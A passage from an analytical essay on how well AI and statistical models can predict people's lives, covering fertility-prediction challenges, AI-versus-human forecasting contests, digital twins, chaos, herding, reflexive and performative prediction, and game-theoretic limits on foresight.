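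Counting correct answers would have told the organisers little, because a model that predicted "no child" for everyone in the registers would have been right 85% of the time. They used a measure called F1, which combines a model's precision (how many of its picks are right) with its recall (how many of the new parents it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does badly on either measure scores low. The best register model scored 0.59. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 150 had a child, it would predict a child for about 175 people. About 96 of those predictions would be correct, and it would miss the other 54 parents. The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified about the same share of parents, 66%, but 91% of its predictions of a child were correct.

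| Prediction based on | F1, registers | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions only | not in the registers | 0.64 |
| The best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

Newer methods did not beat the winning entries, which used gradient-boosted decision trees, a well-established technique that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules. One team adapted life2vec, a 2024 model by Germans Savcisens and colleagues that treats the events of a life like the words of a sentence. Another turned register entries into text and trained a language model on them, as *The Book of Life approach* (2025) proposes. Both teams scored 0.57. Training the best register model on more than about 100,000 people barely improved it. Of the people who had a child, 21% were missed by all five of the best register models.

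Asking people about their plans did help. A model given only whether and when people intended to have a child had an F1 score of 0.64, and most of the survey entries did not beat it. Part of the survey's lead over the registers arose because births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63. Even so, a model trained on data from fewer than 2,000 people did at least as well as one trained on data from 4 million.

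To estimate how much of the remaining error anyone could fix, the researchers built a simulated population in which they knew every cause. They gave each simulated person the age, partnership status and intentions of a real respondent. People who had a partner and wanted a child tried every month, and a random draw decided whether they conceived. The odds depended on their age and on a randomly assigned level of fertility. Another draw decided whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Everyone else could have a child only through contraceptive failure. The researchers then fitted a model that used everyone's age, partnership status and intentions. Only chance could make its predictions wrong, but it still scored just 0.86 to 0.96, depending on which data set the population was based on and how many births came from contraceptive failure.

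Luck in conception and pregnancy therefore explains only part of the survey model's shortfall. The rest must come from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of luck, such as a couple separating or someone losing a job. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high, because people in the simulation never change their minds. But medical data might reveal causes for some of what they count as luck, and the contestants had no health records.

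The ceiling also applies only to a forecast made once, at the end of 2020. A holder who kept reading new data could revise the list every week, and would learn of many pregnancies months before the birth from evidence such as a pharmacy receipt or a message to a sister.

### Hundreds of other outcomes

Births might be unusually hard to predict. To see whether other parts of life are easier, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes with one procedure in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*. They used a study that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. From information collected between birth and age nine, they predicted the family's situation when the child was 15, including household income, the child's health and whether a school had ever suspended the child. They could draw on more than 15,000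 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

Their measure, R², compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to person *i*, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A perfect model scores 1, one that only matches the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. Because R² uses squared errors, a model with that score reduces the typical error by only about 1.5%. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than the average.

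The ten most predictable outcomes scored between 0.49 and 0.63. Eight were measures of height, weight or skin colour. The other two were household income and whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent. All ten tend to change slowly or steadily, so their values at age nine are a good guide to later ones. Elaborate models added little, with a median gain in R² of 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. For height the gain was about 0.3, but a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at nine, did nearly as well as the best model.

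An earlier contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from the same study. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes, and the organisers reported in 2020 that the best entries only modestly outperformed a linear model with four variables. The results for 484 outcomes make it much less likely that those six just happened to be hard to predict.

These results still don't apply to every use of prediction. Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families and predicted six years ahead, whereas a welfare agency may need to predict only a few weeks ahead. They used standard methods, and call it an open question how newer ones would do. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built one candidate by training a language model with 24 billion parameters on life histories written as text. Cantrell and colleagues' test was easier than real use in one respect, because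 their models learned from and predicted the same generation of children, so the patterns had no time to go out of date.

### Forecasting public events

Forecasters of public events usually give probabilities, so a score has to give more credit to a 95% forecast than to a 55% forecast when the event happens. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 55% forecast scores 0.2025. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

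A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. If 5% of a large set of events happen, someone who gives each one a 5% probability will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular event. For that reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares their scores with the score from using base rates alone.

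Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs the most direct contest between AI and people. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, but the professionals' lead has shrunk from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026.

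The best human forecasters still do better than any single bot. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The typical bot is also far behind the best bots, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. Other AI systems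 did better than the superforecasters on questions about data series such as share prices, where looking up many numbers helps.

*Not So Fast* (July 2026), a reply from Good Judgment, objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though earlier research found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute itself accepts that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

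Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin". Metaculus's results for spring and summer 2026 have since made that argument much weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 blog post that set off the dispute, had estimated that the very best people were still ahead and expected the bots to catch up in about six months. The Metaculus results roughly fit that.

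Another problem affects both sides of the ForecastBench comparison. For each market question, forecasters are shown the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) compared the performance of 527 forecasters with how they would have done by copying that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

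The benchmark's own AI models depended heavily on the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the best AI would probably lose less without a price. The difference still matters to the AI's holder, because anyone can look up a market price, and a forecast that repeats it gives the holder no information that others lack. Many of the questions a ruler cares about most, such as whether a garrison would obey an order to fire, also have no market.

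An AI that matches superforecasters is also still well short of functional omniscience. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. A forecaster who always says either 91% or 9%, and is right 91% of the time, would score about the same as the superforecasters. In the strike example, that forecaster would close just over half the gap between knowing only the odds and knowing the outcome. The AI systems have come close to being epistemically efficient relative to the best people, but a great deal of uncertainty remains that neither can remove.

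AI can forecast many more questions than human forecasters can. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A finance ministry could run an AI every night on each of 10,000 firms, far more than it could hire superforecasters to follow. De Neufville adds that a probability alone is often of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know what would make the event more or less likely.

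The contests also use questions that anyone can research from public sources. A government with access to private messages and bank records might do much better on some of these questions, but the contests didn't test that.

### Imitating people

Governments and companies often want to know how people would react to something that hasn't happened, such as a new tax or a price rise. Asking a language model that imitates those people would be cheaper and more discreet than asking the people themselves. Researchers call a model that imitates one real person a digital twin. They usually make one by putting the person's earlier answers into the model's prompt and telling it to respond as that person would.

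The early results looked impressive. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, built a twin from each interview, and compared each twin's answers with the person's. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85.

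*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the scores as 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and 0.66 on economic games in which people divide or risk money. A model given only people's demographic details already scored 0.74 on the survey, so two hours of interview added just 0.09. Results were similar for digital twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public data set with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts those twins' accuracy at 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the consistency people showed with their own answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

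In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies and compared their responses with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

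| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The accuracy column looks good only because random answers already score 0.629. Adding 500 answers about someone's personality, reasoning and preferences did not significantly improve accuracy over using 14 demographic facts. The correlation column is more informative because it measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher answers than others. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 still corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

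Later studies mostly agree. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) concludes that more detailed descriptions of people do not make the imitations faithful to individuals. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predict the life satisfaction of World Values Survey respondents from their profiles, on a scale of 1 to 10. The predictions largely preserved the differences between richer and poorer groups, but they varied much less than people's real answers. The models had trouble identifying poor people who were satisfied and rich people who were dissatisfied.

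### Totals and individuals

The number of births in a country can be much easier to predict than who will have a child, because individual surprises tend to cancel out. Suppose that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of having a child, independently of the others. On average, *Np* of them will have one, and the typical distance from that average, the standard deviation, is

√(N · p · (1 − p))

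If each of 5.88 million people independently has a 15% chance of being a parent, the expected number of parents is 882,000, with a standard deviation of about 870, or 0.1% of that number. A forecaster could therefore predict the total almost exactly without being more than 15% confident that any particular person is a parent.

Real people are not independent, since a recession can lead many couples to wait. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's outcomes, the standard deviation becomes

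N · √(p · (1 − p) · (1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in any pair of people, raises the standard deviation from 870 to about 66,000, or 7.5% of the total. Adding more people doesn't remove this error. Forecasting a total therefore depends mainly on foreseeing the shocks that everyone shares, and individual profiles may not help with that. Similarly, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) write in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems* that researchers can often work out how a system responds to a stimulus overall, but not how strongly it will respond on one occasion.

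The same cancelling happens when several measures of one person's life are averaged. Cantrell and colleagues found that composite measures, such as an index of hardship that averages 11 items, were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. A teenager's overall grades, for example, are easier to predict than their mark on one mathematics test.

Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions, and the errors of simulated people often point the same way. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the simulated twins' average answer differed from the real people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about how far off an average taken from ten real people would be. A company that simulates a million customers with the same model mostly repeats the same error, so it could get about as accurate an average by surveying ten real customers.

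The accuracy the holder needs depends on what it wants to do. A seller can profit from weak predictions about individuals because each mistake costs it little. Suppose a catalogue of baby clothes costs $1 to send and earns $4 if it reaches someone who will have a child. Only 15% of people will, so sending it to everyone would lose money. Per 1,000 people, a seller using the best Dutch register model, which has an F1 of only 0.59, would send 175 catalogues, reach 96 future parents and make a profit of about $209. That is nearly half the $450 it would make with perfect knowledge. To decide how many baby clothes to make, the seller needs to predict only how many people will have a child, not which people.

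A political campaign can also use a rough ranking of voters to decide whom to contact, because it loses little by spending money on a voter who was never going to change sides. Predicting whether the campaign will win requires an estimate of the total vote. In a close race, an error shared across the predictions for individual voters may be larger than the margin, and knowing more about each voter doesn't necessarily reduce that error.

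A ruler can also do a lot with totals, such as tax revenue, demand for hospital beds and the number of recruits, which can be predicted without knowing what any one person will do. But a ruler's survival may depend on a few people, too few for their unexpected choices to average out. If 20 ministers each independently have an even chance of backing a motion, the expected number of votes is 10, but the standard deviation is 2.2, enough to change the result. Accurate predictions about generals on average also don't help a ruler who has to know whether a particular general would join a coup. Surveillance may catch an existing plot, but if the general hasn't decided yet, there is no plan to find.

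### Would reading people's messages change this?

These studies may not show how well a frontier model could predict people's lives. They used surveys and registers, and mostly older methods, whereas a government or a company that runs an AI assistant could give a frontier model years of someone's private messages. The teams in the births challenge built their register models between July and October 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

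The births challenge partly supports this reply. The most useful information was what people said they intended to do, which the registers lacked and private messages often contain. Someone who is trying for a baby may have told a friend, a doctor and an AI assistant. Combining sources also helps. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data. Messages would also keep the forecast up to date, whereas the contestants had to predict three years ahead from a fixed date.

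But blaming the methods probably goes too far. Very different models got nearly the same score and missed many of the same parents, which suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict the outcomes. More intelligence would not help a model predict an outcome that depended on a plan nobody recorded.

Studies that gave language models people's own words have also had mixed results. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) had GPT-5 predict people's decisions from interviews, and concludes that interviews bring out people's traits but not the rules they use to decide. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. Most models' predictions stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not mean that a model had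 captured the individual's personality. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and an interview or a sample of writing reveals far less than a complete inbox. People also write differently when telling a spouse why they want to leave a job than when answering an interviewer.

A proper test would take volunteers' messages up to a certain date, have a frontier model predict what they would do in the following months, and compare the results with two simple alternatives: using a few demographic facts, and asking people what they intend to do. None of these studies did that. The gains would probably be large for things people plan and discuss, such as moving house, changing jobs or having a child. They would be smaller for events that depend on accidents or on other people's decisions, such as an injury or a dismissal.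 Reading everyone's messages would help predict other people's decisions, since an event that surprises one person, such as a dismissal, has often been planned by someone else, such as the employer.

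## Why people who react are hard to predict

Better data and methods should remove some errors in today's forecasts. Several arguments from physics, economics and philosophy imply that other errors would remain however much the holder knew, because small unknowns can grow into large ones, people copy one another, and people who hear a forecast can act on it. Each argument has some merit, but a holder can often work around the problem it describes.

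### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. Two paths that start almost together hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, so the gap between them grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom in the ball's position becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. By then, even a superintelligence could not tell whether the ball will hit the next disk, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain.

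Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, give a general formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays reliable:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ / δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely then extends the forecast by about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by only about twenty.

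*Predictability*, a review of the same subject, calls this formula too naive for realistic systems, partly because errors grow faster at some times than at others. The limit may be stricter in the atmosphere, where errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so even a vanishingly small error should spoil a forecast after a finite time. Meteorologists have usually put this limit, known as the butterfly effect, at about two weeks.

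AI weather models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, even though small errors in them do not grow as the butterfly effect requires. An earlier estimate, reported in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), held that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

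To find out why, the researchers trained AI models on a simulated system with 8 slow variables, which stood for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stood for small eddies. A model given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. It had learned how the eddies usually affect the large patterns without taking on the eddies' fast-growing errors. The AI model Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days in the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time, but for only 2.0 days in the one-hour version. If societies resemble the atmosphere in this respect, a finance ministry might forecast unemployment better with a coarse model than with one that follows every worker from minute to minute.

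The two-week limit is in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its output matched what had happened. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they could find those conditions only because they already knew the outcome. The same conditions reduced the error of a second AI model by at most 21%, so part of the gain probably came from correcting the first model's faults.

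It is less clear how much chaos limits predictions about people. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that chaos in the brain probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable, and that this might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that chaos can occur in single nerve cells, in traffic, and in the retina when a light flashes more than 15 times a second. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings of the whole brain show chaos or just noise.

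Even if a brain's activity is unpredictable from one second to the next, an employer can predict that most of the staff will come to work on Monday. Habits, contracts and alarm clocks keep small disturbances from changing what people do. Chaos matters most where nothing does this, as when someone is torn between two choices or a committee is evenly split.

### Steering instead of forecasting

The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also imply that humans can't plan, yet they do so successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are to find. The post adds that control can make a chaotic system predictable. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically,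 but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

A holder who can keep intervening needs only short forecasts. If errors double daily but the holder measures again and adjusts every morning, the error never exceeds twice that of a single measurement. Steering well for a month then requires thirty one-day forecasts, which are much easier to make than one thirty-day forecast.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this on a chaotic model with three variables. Its path circles within one of two "wings" and switches to the other at irregular times. They tried to keep the path in one wing with a control program that received only noisy measurements. The program ran three slightly different forecasts at a time. Whenever at least one forecast showed a switch, the program nudged the system towards a forecast that showed none. Nudges only 3%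 as large as the typical measurement error could be enough to keep the path in one wing.

The program still had to forecast some way ahead. It often succeeded when its forecasts covered about four circuits of the wing, but rarely when they covered less than two and a half. Nudges in random directions did not work well. So a holder who steers still needs foresight, but much less of it.

AI Impacts adds that the controller has to act faster than the errors grow and be able to act on the same things that disturb the system. Complete control of a brain would take corrections more than once a second, some at microscopic points inside it. A holder rarely needs that much control. An employer who wants to avoid a strike can check the mood in the factory every week and deal with complaints before they spread.

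### When people copy one another

Complaints spread because people watch what others do, and this creates a different kind of unpredictability. The best-known demonstration is the Music Lab experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). On the experiment's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

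A song's market share varied more between the eight worlds than between random groups of people who had chosen independently, so success didn't depend only on the songs and the audience's tastes. The most popular songs were also further ahead of the rest than they were among the independent choosers. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, in which the website ranked the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

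The worlds differed in who arrived and in what order, so an observer who knew when each person would log on, and how each would react to every possible chart, could have calculated the results. Salganik and colleagues' conclusion that there are limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But no holder is close to knowing that much, since even 500 survey answers predict poorly what one person will do.

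Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows how copying can make an outcome unpredictable at first and easy to predict later. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, even to someone with a perfect description of the urn. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share will probably be within about five percentage points of 70%.

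A holder that can't pick next year's hit song may therefore still spot it weeks before anyone else by watching early downloads. A company that runs the chart can also create hits. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants a chart that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Whether a small protest grows may similarly depend on who turns up first.

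### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts. A prediction is reflexive if it changes what it predicts, either because people learn of it or because someone uses it to decide how to treat them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each percentage point that a pollster announces for the candidate costs 0.2 points, because confident supporters stay at home. If *a* is the announced share and *s* is the actual share, then

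s = 0.6 − 0.2a

If the pollster announces 0.6, which would have been correct if kept secret, the candidate gets 0.48 and loses. If the pollster announces 0.5, the candidate gets 0.5. A public forecast can therefore be correct, but the pollster has to account for its effect on voters.

Voters who see a forecast may move towards the leading party or towards one that is behind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, call the first a "bandwagon effect" and the second an "underdog effect". A pollster who doesn't know which effect is stronger doesn't know whether to raise or lower the leading party's forecast share.

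In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly general conditions there is a public forecast that will be correct even though people react to it. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the outcome must stay within fixed bounds and change continuously with the announcement. A forecast of a single vote share shows why this is enough. If the pollster announces 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster announces 100%, it can't be higher. Because the result changes continuously with the announcement, it must equal the forecast for at least one announcement from 0% to 100%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

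A pollster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. In the example, a pollster could find it by polling repeatedly and announcing each time the result that the previous announcement would have produced. The announcements would be 60%, 48%, 50.4%, 49.9% and so on, settling at 50%. But suppose voters reacted six times as strongly, so that *s* = 1.1 − 1.2*a*. A forecast of 50% would still be correct, but the same method would give 60%, 38%, 64%, 33%, moving further from 50% each time.

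To calculate the right forecast directly, the pollster has to know how people will react to it, including how much they will believe it. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn this. In some models, no statistically correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that this can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases the prediction on a very narrow class of data.

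Continuity also fails for a person who always does the opposite of what a forecaster announces. She drives if told she will take the train and takes the train if told she will drive, so no definite announcement can be right. A crowd of such people is easier to forecast because some react to a weak forecast and others only to a strong one, so the total changes gradually.

Palacio-Vera models two kinds of people in a crowd. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no private forecast could have been right, because the forecaster chooses the outcome by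 announcing it.

People who react to forecasts are not necessarily hard to control. A woman who always does the opposite of what is forecast can make any public forecast of her choice wrong, but if whoever holds the AI wants her to take the train, they only have to announce that she will drive.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such problems, which they called performative prediction. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In this framework, the data depend on which forecasting rule someone puts into use. A bank that predicts defaults and sets interest rates accordingly will change who defaults. A rule's true error, its performative risk, is therefore its average squared error on the outcomes that follow from using it:

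PR(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D₍ₕ₎ [(y − h(x))²]

Here *h*(*x*) is the forecast for a person with characteristics *x*, *y* is what happens, and *D*(*h*) is the population that results when the holder uses rule *h*.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) partly answers Morgenstern by proving that a forecaster can always make calibrated predictions, even when the predictions influence the events. Calibrated means that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The forecaster doesn't have to know in advance how people will react, because it can learn this from the results, but it may have to choose some predictions at random. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the method suits a lender with a million customers much better than a ruler who wants to foresee a single coup.

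But calibration may not be very useful. Perdomo also proved that predictions can be perfectly calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose depositors trust a forecaster so much that the probability of a run on any bank equals whatever probability the forecaster announces. If it announces 50% for each of 100 banks, about 50 will suffer a run. The forecast is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, the same score someone who knows nothing would get by always answering 50%.

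The forecaster could get a perfect score of 0 by announcing 0% for every bank, since no runs would follow. Announcing 100% for every bank would also score 0, because every bank would suffer a run. The accuracy score is the same whether the forecasts save the banks or ruin them. A company or government that trains an AI only to predict accurately, and then lets its predictions influence people, may end up with a system that makes people more predictable rather than one that understands them better.

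### People who game a known rule

Perdomo assumes that a forecast can change what happens to people but not the characteristics it is based on. In practice, people often change those too. Suppose a lender finds that 95% of applicants who pay their phone bills early repay their loans, compared with 80% of other applicants, and that half of all applicants pay early. Once applicants learn that the lender favors early payers, they all start paying early. The repayment rate among early payers then falls to 87.5%, the average for all applicants, and the lender can no longer use early payment to predict who will repay.

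French peasants gamed the tax on doors and windows in much the same way. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Even a holder who understood the society perfectly at the start can therefore make that knowledge out of date by using it.

An AI can make its predictions harder to game by combining thousands of signals and retraining as people adapt. It can also rely on signals that are hard to fake, such as ten years of steady employment rather than one bill paid early. Some attempts to score well even help the AI's holder, since a person who takes a better job to get a loan is more likely to repay it. But people who want to hide something will put far more effort into deception than a loan applicant would, so the signals a government most wants may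 become unreliable the fastest.

### Keeping the forecast secret

Much of this difficulty disappears if the holder keeps the predictions secret. The secret forecast of 60% for the candidate was correct, and a prediction sealed in an envelope can be right even about the woman who always does the opposite of any prediction she hears. A rule for judging loan applications is also harder to game if applicants don't know it.

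Secrecy lasts only until the holder visibly acts on what it knows. If the employer's AI predicts a strike in March and the employer fills its warehouses in February, the union can see the lorries and may delay the strike until the stocks run down. The Allies faced the same problem during the Second World War, when they read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. Before attacking a convoy they had found this way, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the Germans would think the plane had found it.

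Such cover takes time and money, and it doesn't always work. If each use of a secret source has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, the holder can expect about ten uses before losing it. The holder should save the source for the decisions that matter most and ignore what it knows in many smaller ones.

Acting on a forecast also makes the forecast harder to check. If the employer raises wages because its AI predicted a strike, and no strike follows, the AI may have been wrong, or the pay rise may have worked. To find out which, the employer would have to ignore some of the warnings and see what happened. A holder that always acts on its forecasts can gradually lose track of how accurate they are.

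Exposure can sometimes help the employer, though. If the union sees the full warehouses and calls off the strike for good, the employer gains more than it would have by hiding what it knew.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument against predicting history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The course of history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, as the effects of the steam engine and the contraceptive pill show. But "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict by scientific methods the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper meant this to apply to calculating machines as well as scientists.

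The argument rules out less than it seems to. A forecaster can't describe a future battery in full without inventing it, but can still estimate from past trends that batteries will cost half as much in ten years. Governments and companies can base many decisions on such estimates. Popper also accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions.

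The argument also applies to what the predictor itself doesn't yet know. An AI far ahead of a society might be able to foresee the discoveries its people will make over the next ten years, because it has already made them. It could not foresee its own later discoveries this way. If its holder uses those discoveries, the society will change in ways the AI could not have described beforehand. An AI that does much of a society's research therefore makes that society harder for itself to predict.

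### Two predictors facing each other

The physicist David Wolpert's 2008 paper *Physical limits of inference* studies what happens when both sides have a powerful predictor. In his mathematical model, a user sets a device to a question, and the device answers yes or no. One device can infer another if, for every question about the other's answer, some setting guarantees a correct reply. Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if their users can choose the settings independently.

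The proof supposes that two governments each own such a device. The first government asks its device whether the other device will answer yes, and the second asks its device whether the other will answer no. If the first device answers yes, it is right only if the second also answers yes, but the second's yes is right only if the first answered no. If the first device answers no, it is right only if the second also answers no, but the second's no is right only if the first answered yes. One of the two devices must therefore be wrong, however powerful they are and whatever the laws of physics.

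If each government chooses at random between those two questions, the questions conflict half the time, and in every conflict exactly one device is wrong. So if the first device is always right, the second can be right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

The theorem matters when each side wants to know what the other will decide and bases its own decision on the answer. It doesn't stop two rival AIs from predicting each other well on most practical questions, such as how many ships the other side will build. Two governments with equally good AIs may therefore foresee almost everything about each other's societies except the decisions they make in response to each other. The theorem also doesn't stop one device from inferring the other, so it doesn't protect people who have no comparable device.

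### When foresight is a handicap

Foresight can even leave its owner worse off. The political scientist Steven Brams showed this in *Superior Beings* (1983), which uses game theory to study the powers people attribute to God. His paradox of omniscience arises in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A strike has the same structure if both sides would lose badly when neither gave way. The table ranks the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the employer's result first.

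| | Union gives way | Union holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer gives way | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Employer holds out | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

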